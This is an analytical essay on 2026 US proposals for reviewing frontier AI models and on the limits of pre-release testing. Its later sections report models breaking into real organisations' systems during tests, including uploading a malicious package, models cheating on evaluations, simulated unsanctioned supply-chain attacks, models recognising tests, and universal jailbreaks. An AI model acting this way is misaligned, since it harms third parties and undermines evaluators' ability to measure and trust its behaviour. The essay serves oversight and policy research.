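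The draft had two main parts. The first was a duty of care, which would require companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The second part would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court.

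The duty of care would apply to a company's conduct, while the power to block would apply to the model itself. A developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would have met its duty even if its model turned out to be extremely dangerous, but the power to block could still keep that model off the market. Using both is sensible, but the blocking power needs a standard for "unsafe", and with no published text it was impossible to tell whether the draft had one. Stan noted that the senators had not settled how much power government would hold.

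They also disagreed about who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. On 16 September a coalition that included ARI, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen wrote to the leaders of both parties in the Senate. The coalition asked for binding safety standards set by government, and for independent examination of models before companies deployed them internally or publicly (ARI, 2026). It also asked senators not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones, a direct objection to the draft, which would have overridden state AI laws.

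The pressure to act was unusually strong that month. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned, saying that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and AI-related shares fell around the world after the heads of several leading companies called for slower development. Even so, the talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections.

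On the same day, Warner sought unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, a mandatory-review bill. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported that Warner would keep pressing for the bill but expected Congress to be away until after the elections.

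Cruz's objection is poor evidence of what the Senate thought, because nobody voted and a large majority might have supported the bill or opposed it. Cruz had himself been negotiating over a power to block models, so he may have objected more to Warner's terms, or to losing control of the subject, than to mandatory review.

### Cantwell's principles and the hazard scale

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework on 7 October. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents six principles to guide legislation and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms from AI. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) highlighted the role it gives to federal testing. The principles are not binding, and they could lead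 to a bill with a release gate or to one that only made testing compulsory.

The Cato Institute's reply focused more on state laws than on testing. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, thought that a federal framework could be good for consumers and industry, but only if it replaced state laws, because a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". This is close to the reverse of the coalition's position in September. The disagreement helps explain why a bill can stall even when senators from both parties accept some kind of federal review. One side sees overriding state law as the main benefit of a federal statute, while the other would accept it only in exchange for strict federal rules.

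*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a document from November, is modelled on how older dangers are handled. It lists no author, so it is hard to judge how much political support it has. Under the framework, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would place AI models on a common scale of hazard levels, with required safeguards for each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would publish the scale and a plan for using it within six months.

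The scale imitates two existing systems. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities by how much harm an accident could do, and American laboratories that handle microbes follow biosafety levels. These range from open-bench work with organisms that don't normally make healthy people ill to work in sealed suits with viruses such as Ebola. The advantage of a scale over a single pass mark is that a somewhat dangerous model gets somewhat stronger safeguards, and examiners don't have to sort every model into safe or unsafe.

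The comparison is harder to apply at the highest levels. Biosafety rules keep pathogens such as Ebola inside laboratories, while a hazardous AI model may be released to the public with safeguards. Following the biosafety approach would mean limiting the most hazardous models to a few vetted users, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Agencies would also need to reclassify a model whenever its developer gave it new tools or changed its safeguards, a problem laboratories rarely have with viruses.

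*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes placing federal examiners inside the leading companies, with full access to their facilities and models, to review safeguards while models are being built. It compares them to the Pentagon staff who oversee production in weapons makers' factories. Permanent examiners could catch dangers from a model's internal use that a pre-release review would miss. The framework is much firmer about military systems than about public ones. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would need a documented risk assessment and independent tests before deployment. For a model sold to the public, the required safeguards might act as a condition of release, but the framework never explicitly gives examiners the power to refuse one. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks, recklessly disregarded warning signs or misrepresented their systems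 could face civil liability and penalties.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expected AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer wrote that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature.

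The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and both of Warner's bills will expire when the current Congress ends, and will have to be reintroduced, unless Congress passes them in its last weeks. The change of majority may help them more than the delay hurts. Cantwell, as the senior Democrat, would normally replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, which had the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and Warner's July bill before it, and would decide which bills get a hearing and a committee vote. Cruz's single objection would also matter less, since the leaders of a majority can schedule an ordinary vote instead of asking for unanimous consent.

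Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats will probably need some Republicans. They could approach Hawley, who has sponsored mandatory testing, and Thune and Cruz, who were at least willing to discuss a power to block releases. Democrats are also divided, and some would prefer a ban on superintelligence. Other members of Congress support audits with no approval stage.

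The president is a bigger obstacle. He disclaimed mandatory licensing in his June order, and in September he chose a voluntary accord over a legal requirement. If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

By then, industry had moved some way towards Congress's position. Microsoft, which did not sign the September accord, published *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) in December. It called for government testing of the most advanced models before release and said it was "time to make that testing mandatory under the rule of law". OpenAI had already accepted compulsory evaluation in June. Neither company asked for government approval of each model, though Microsoft wanted to discuss placing the most dangerous capabilities off limits. A bill that requires developers to submit to testing would therefore face less industry resistance than one that lets officials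 refuse a release, and it seems more likely to reach Trump's desk.

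## Controls other than a gate at release

Some critics doubt that the day of release is the best time to control a frontier model. Supporters of disclosure and audits think officials don't yet know enough to approve or refuse models. They would rather make developers publish evidence while the rest of society strengthens its defences. Other critics think release is too late, because a model can break into outside systems or help build its successor while its developer is still testing it.

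### Three state laws built on disclosure

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model, and large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, large developers must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

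No official has to approve any of these documents before the model goes on sale. A developer could comply by writing a weak framework and following it, although anyone could read the framework and complain.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also hire an independent auditor every year, which New York and California do not require (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor reports on whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, not on whether its models are safe.

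The three laws have nearly identical definitions, so a developer can prepare much the same documents for each. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed this as "reverse federalism", in which states create a national standard by copying one another. Advocates tried and failed to get audits into the California and New York laws too.

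In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue for starting with disclosure. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, the dangers may arrive first. The paper presents SB 53 as a way to avoid both problems, because it lets companies design their own precautions, makes them publish the evidence, and uses that evidence to inform later laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favors starting with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

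This is a good argument against writing a pass mark into law now, but not against compulsory testing without a veto, because such testing would also produce evidence. Disclosure gives officials very little time to act, because a developer can publish its report just before launch. Singer and colleagues themselves call SB 53 a first step. They want California to build up its evaluators, get fuller reports of serious incidents and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

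### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. On 23 July, they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill since its referral to two House committees that day.

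The sponsors made several changes between the draft and the bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft defined a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The bill instead relies mainly on spending and has three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one below. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the thresholds.

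| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model before or at deployment; report critical incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Published safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration |
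| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), large developers could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without registering. Registration would be a lighter requirement than a licence, since a developer would only have to file a statement naming itself, its owners and its contacts, and pay a fee. A new under secretary of commerce could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. That would keep the number of covered companies manageable, but it could leave out a dangerous model trained efficiently with less computing power.

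The verifiers are the most ambitious part of the bill. They would judge whether a very large developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and report at least every six months. The auditors that companies agreed to hire under the September accord only check whether a company's controls work as intended. Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, likes the bill because it lets competing verifiers improve their methods instead of fixing one test in law.

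The bill doesn't clearly make companies do exactly what their verifier considers necessary, although Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that a Trahan aide promised in June that it would. A developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done, or planned to do, about the recommendations. The verifier would then have a week to say whether this was enough, and the under secretary would receive the answer. The bill sets no automatic penalty if it wasn't, though the under secretary could write rules about when corrective action is mandatory.

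Verifiers would have a reason to be demanding, because a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. But the bill would protect a licensed verifier from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. That might persuade more organisations to take on the work, but people harmed by a careless verifier would have little chance of getting compensation from it.

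The verifiers would take a long time to start work. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. If the first verifier with room for a client got its licence at the end of November, very large developers would have until November 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until May 2029. That is far too slow for anyone who shares Amodei's view that one or two years of progress could produce extremely powerful AI.

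Until then, the FRONTIER Act would rely mainly on disclosure, yearly compliance audits and an emergency power. The commerce secretary could use that power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. Developers would never need permission to release a model. The Senate draft that Stan described would have gone further by letting the government block certain models it judged unsafe.

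The order would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might have protected Anthropic from the overnight freeze it faced in the summer, unless officials had argued that their export controls rested on other grounds.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, argues that officials would receive a lot of information but could act only on very large dangers. A model that escaped from a test would count as a reportable loss of control even if it harmed nobody, but to stop the model, the secretary would have to find an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. If a model broke into one company's network, the Commerce Department would get a report within 72 hours but probably couldn't order anything.

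*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does little to set up an office for the new under secretary, who would have to write the rules, license the verifiers, review incident reports and advise on emergency orders.

Most of the political opposition has concerned state laws. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the existing minimum into a "federal ceiling". The bill's narrower override would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. It still covers the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws, and would probably prevent Massachusetts from going further.

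### Massachusetts would test the models themselves

On 24 July the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill that would require outside evaluators to examine frontier models for catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. The findings would become public, but the state couldn't use them to halt development, according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*.

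The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment, would give evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and the right to question the developer. The evaluators would say whether they agreed with the developer's risk report, which would have to cover any internal model materially more capable than those it has released. They would also assess how far the models could automate AI research, which few other proposals would have an outsider examine regularly.

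Anthropic supports the provision, which closely resembles its own federal framework. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google and OpenAI disagree. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people.

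The amendment doesn't make a developer wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, so any delay would come from the work involved or the developer's own caution. A bigger weakness is that findings could arrive late. If an evaluation finished on 10 January, the next would be due by 10 May. A model released on 20 January could be on the market for almost four months before an evaluator reported on it. The public might wait another month to read the report, and by then the developer might well have replaced the model.

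The bill may not survive. The state House passed its own version without the AI provisions, and negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, wrote on 6 December that the bill would lapse if they did not agree by 5 January.

### The case for resilience

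Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put less weight on controlling models. They accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They call for institutional reform and consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

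Resilience means making an attack less likely to succeed and easier to recover from, whichever model the attacker used. A hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack planned with a closed American model, an open Chinese one or no AI. Transformer reported that in June Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a letter asking Congress to require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders. Screening could stop someone who had already got dangerous instructions from a model, so it would still help after a release gate had failed.

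This is the best reason to spend money on resilience even if Congress also creates a gate. But resilience takes time, as Project Glasswing shows. In November Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported a count of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The list had 217 marked as fixed, about 4 per cent of the total, and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Some of the reports may have been recent, but thousands of unrepaired flaws leave software poorly defended against the next capable model. A delay before release would give maintainers more time, so Kapoor and colleagues' argument is a better reason to add resilience than to reject review.

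### Break-ins during testing

Events in 2026 strongly supported the view that controls at release come too late. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

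Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to the faulty set-up and partly to the models' behaviour. The models had seen evidence that the systems were real, discounted it and recklessly carried on with their tasks. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins during tests of their models, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped cause one of that company's incidents.

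A release gate would not have prevented these break-ins unless it also set rules for the tests. It might increase the danger, because examiners would run more hacking tests and would need well-sealed environments. UK government testers reported a separate incident with an Anthropic model. The obvious remedy is a security standard for anyone who tests a dangerous model, including the government, and a duty to tell victims quickly when something goes wrong.

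Voluntary disclosure has been slow. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule, a report would go to the US Commerce Department but not necessarily to the foreign government whose data the agent had reached.

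### Models that help to build other models

Internal deployment also lets a developer use a model for AI research before anyone outside has examined it. According to Anthropic figures from June, reported by Transformer, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code. By October AI could also help to decide what to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks, with a fixed coding agent to run the experiments they designed. Compared with the best human attempt on each task, the model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently.

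Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, uses it until April to help build a successor, and then submits it for a 30-day review. If the examiners refuse to approve it, the gate will keep the model from the public but will not have slowed those three months of work on the successor, which may be more dangerous.

Dave Kasten, quoted by Transformer, thought Trump's 30-day window was a reasonable compromise but was more worried about internal use. He noted that Anthropic's staff had Mythos for about a month before the US government knew about it. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act would give officials summaries of the risk from internal use, but quarterly summaries could arrive after most of the research was over.

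### Pausing, slowing and capping development

On 30 November Anthropic announced several controls that apply before release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei said the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. A developer that produced a new model every two months would be unable to use its newest model for this research about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, which is in effect a self-imposed release gate.

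In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The small effect isn't very surprising, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors haven't stopped. The estimate is a strong argument against relying on one company to slow the field, but it is little evidence of whether Anthropic's next model will be safer. Six weeks of security work could still be worthwhile even if the delay barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

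On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text.

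To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a passage and records the probability that it assigned to each piece of text that actually came next. For N pieces with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If a model gave each correct piece of text a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A developer can measure perplexity during pretraining, long before a model is ready for release, so a limit on it could stop a training run as well as a launch.

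Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he had serious doubts about the measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The last objection seems especially damaging, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could therefore stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous. Limits based on several tests of dangerous abilities would be harder to evade, but they would bring back the disagreements over what to test.

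Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Unlike a release gate, the ban would cover dangerous research inside a company, so a developer could not avoid it by keeping a model private.

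It is hard to decide which systems to ban. Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. That ban targets the danger more directly, but a law would still have to distinguish recursive self-improvement from ordinary programming help at a company where AI writes most of the code. One possible test is whether people still choose the experiments and approve the results, but a hurried researcher could approve everything the model suggested.

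A release gate can be combined with these controls. ARI's design counts internal use as deployment, so its examiners could step in before a model begins months of research. A gate at public release would still be useful against misuse, because even a model that behaves well inside the company may help a criminal once millions of people can use it.

### Open-weight and foreign models

American rules can legally cover foreign developers, but in practice the government has little influence over a foreign company that posts its model's parameters online for free. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the three state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. The FRONTIER Act covers developers in "interstate or foreign commerce".

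The FRONTIER Act treats the release of a model's parameters as an example of a substantial modification, which would require a new public report. But the developer could publish the report and the parameters at the same time, and an emergency order issued the next day couldn't recall the copies. Audits and disclosure are therefore weakest for open-weight models. Unlike any later control, a gate could keep an American developer's parameters private until the examiners had finished.

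The same gate couldn't stop a developer in China from publishing a similar model. Transformer reported in June that Neo Research, a safety research group in Asia, had put the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Pro roughly three to six months behind the Western frontier in general ability and cybersecurity risk. With a gap of that size, if the gate kept a dangerous American model from being released in January, people might be able to download a comparable one between April and July.

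Hassabis proposes applying the same test to every model deployed in the United States, wherever it comes from. This would protect American customers from unsafe products, but not from an attacker abroad who had downloaded an untested model.

Defenders can also reply, correctly, that a few months are valuable if trusted partners use them to repair software, as Project Glasswing's partners did. But thousands of flaws were still unrepaired in November, which suggests that the partners would need much longer to finish.

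A gate might also slow some foreign developers. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. This would be harder to do with an American model that wasn't yet on sale. It is unclear how much this would help. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quoted an American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

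The rule is hardest to defend when an American company wants to publish a model no more capable than a Chinese one that anyone can already download. Blocking the American model would add almost no safety, and customers who wanted to run their own model could choose the Chinese one. A sensible gate would exempt such models and focus on open releases that would give the public a dangerous ability for the first time.

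## Can the tests support a pass or fail verdict?

A regime that blocks some models and exempts others needs a reviewer who can tell them apart. The reviewer has to give a yes-or-no answer, but evaluations produce scores and lists of failures, often with wide margins of error. They are also much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

### What each kind of test can show

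A capability test measures what a model can do when the tester wants it to succeed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the UK AI Safety Institute, hides a "flag", a sequence of letters and numbers, in a simulated computer system. The model must find it by hacking within set rules, as AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains. AISI can switch off the developer's cyber filters for these tests. A model that finds the flag within the rules can do that kind of hacking. If it doesn't find the flag, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it poor tools or too little time.

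*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR's staff first adjust the model's tools using a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, for about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take a day, but restarts and checks for cheating stretch the process to at least one or two weeks.

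A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get dangerous help from the version of the model the public will use. Testers send harmful requests or look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets round the safeguards on almost any subject. Finding one shows that the safeguards can be bypassed, but testers can miss a jailbreak that someone else later finds. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a model that had resisted every known attack in January might not have resisted this one.

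A behavioural test puts a model in a situation where it could misbehave and records what it does. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. The result is a good reason to worry about Astra, but the testers invented the situations, so the rate in ordinary use may be very different.

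The value of a clean result depends on how rare the harm is. If a model gives a harmful answer to a share p of harmful requests, the chance that n independent requests produce no harmful answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses this formula to calculate how many requests a test needs to keep such a model's chance of a clean result below 5 per cent.

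| Harmful answers the model really gives | Requests needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for the first row. But a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests would have a 59 per cent chance of giving none on AdvBench. For help with biological weapons, even one harmful answer in 100,000 might matter, and ruling out that rate would take about three times as many trials as Kaur treats as feasible.

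Real tests are weaker than the table suggests because many of their requests are variations on the same template. If AdvBench's 520 requests came in groups of 25 with mildly correlated results, they would provide only as much information as about 153 independent requests, by Kaur's method.

Skilled attackers can learn much more from each attempt. In one of Kaur's examples, an attack campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If that campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If it instead succeeded against 85 per cent of acceptable models, a failure would lower the odds by only a third. To estimate these rates, examiners need a reference model known to be dangerous. Developers routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost never publish how well their tests did on them.

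### Tests that models outgrow

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found that 29 were so saturated that they could no longer reliably separate the leading models. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, 43 per cent were saturated. Benchmarks with private questions lasted no longer than public ones, though the sample included only four private ones. Hassabis's plan to replace tests every few months is probably a more important protection than his held-out questions.

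Tests of advanced abilities can become too easy within months. In January 2026 METR enlarged its test suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours (METR 2026). By its February progress report, METR considered the suite nearly saturated, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws.

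A perfect score is still useful to a gatekeeper because it is strong evidence that the model can do what the test measures, though it doesn't show where the model's ability stops. After such a score, a developer can no longer argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous, and has to rely on safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) already treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and bases the case for release on their safeguards. As more models reach that level, a gate would depend mainly on safeguard tests, in which a clean result is often weak evidence that the safeguards work.

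### How hard the examiner tries

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a test has to limit how many they may use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised those limits well above the usual ones. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by an average of 11.7 percentage points. Scores rose by a similar amount on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but barely changed on a medical benchmark and one of two software benchmarks. On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

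The number of tokens a model is allowed in testing can change the verdict. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated that leading models could complete hacking tasks about two hours long four times out of five with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks about 14 hours long with 50 million. If a law set the limit at eight hours, the same model would pass with the smaller allowance and fail with the larger one. Regulators could set a standard allowance, but they would have to keep raising it because computing gets cheaper, and an attacker next year may be able to afford far more attempts than the examiner made this year.

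Cheating can make a result even harder to interpret. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in OpenAI's new family, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR normally counts runs in which the model breaks the rules as failures, and on that basis the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting those runs as successes gave more than 270 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400, as R&D World reported. METR regarded none of these figures as robust. If approval required a time horizon below 40 hours, the model would have passed under METR's normal rule and failed under either alternative.

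Sol was an extreme case, but AISI found that every model it checked had tried to cheat in its cyber tests. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. AISI reads transcripts by hand to keep cheating from inflating its published results. It can't rely on asking the models, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The manual checks slow the work, and a 30-day review leaves little time for them.

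Even without much cheating, the margin of error can be too wide for a verdict. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, as Understanding AI noted, partly because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. An examiner enforcing a 24-hour limit could not have said whether the model exceeded it.

### Models that recognise a test

A behavioural test assumes that a model acts in the test as it would elsewhere. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models can tell tests from real use, by showing 12 models a mix of transcripts from both and asking which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and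 Google each did better than their predecessors.

A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily think about it unprompted, or behave differently if it does. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks, including controlling simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which its written reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. But suspicion had no systematic effect on outcomes overall. In one episode, a model reasoned that the correct response might be to refuse, then carried out the hazardous instruction.

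If models behave better when they suspect a test, examiners will underestimate the danger. Examiners can also overestimate it, because a model may act recklessly when it believes that nothing around it is real. Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation when they broke into outside systems. Because the error can be in either direction, examiners can't correct for it by adding a fixed safety margin to every score.

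### Products that change after the test

AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues report that the later one was the first model to solve both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish, so a verdict on the earlier version would have been out of date almost at once. OpenAI's blueprint partly addresses this by requiring a new evaluation when an update crosses a threshold. But a model can become more dangerous without an update if users connect it to better tools or give it more computing power, so a verdict would also need an expiry date.

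### How many dangerous models a proof would need

Hassabis would make his review mandatory once it had proved "effective and robust". To put a number on that standard, a law could, for example, require examiners to show with 95 per cent confidence that their protocol misses fewer than 10 per cent of dangerous models.

A protocol that really misses 10 per cent has a 0.9 chance of catching any one dangerous model. Its chance of catching n of them in a row is 0.9ⁿ, and a perfect record is convincing only when that chance drops below 5 per cent:

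0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

The examiners would therefore need to test 29 dangerous models and catch every one. If one miss were allowed, they would need 46. A stricter standard, that the protocol miss fewer than 1 per cent, would require 299 models with no misses, by the same arithmetic as the first row of Kaur's table.

Developers don't produce dangerous models nearly that fast. McFadyen and colleagues list 12 models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between April 2025 and April 2026. Even if every one had been dangerous, reaching 29 at that pace would have taken about two and a half years. At 36 reviews a year, with one model in six dangerous, it would take nearly five years, and a body that revised its tests every quarter would have revised them 19 times by then.

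Real releases are also poor evidence because nobody labels them as safe or dangerous. If the protocol passes a dangerous model, the examiners may not find out until the model does harm, and perhaps not even then. Undetected errors would make the protocol's record look better than it is.

Examiners could build dangerous models instead. They might take versions without safeguards, train some of them to hide an ability, mix these with harmless models, and give the set to testers who don't know which is which. AISI used an exercise of this general kind, called an auditing game, to evaluate ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform. With 29 dangerous models and 29 harmless ones, a trial might take months instead of years. It would also count false alarms, which is essential because a protocol that failed every model would catch all 29 dangerous ones.

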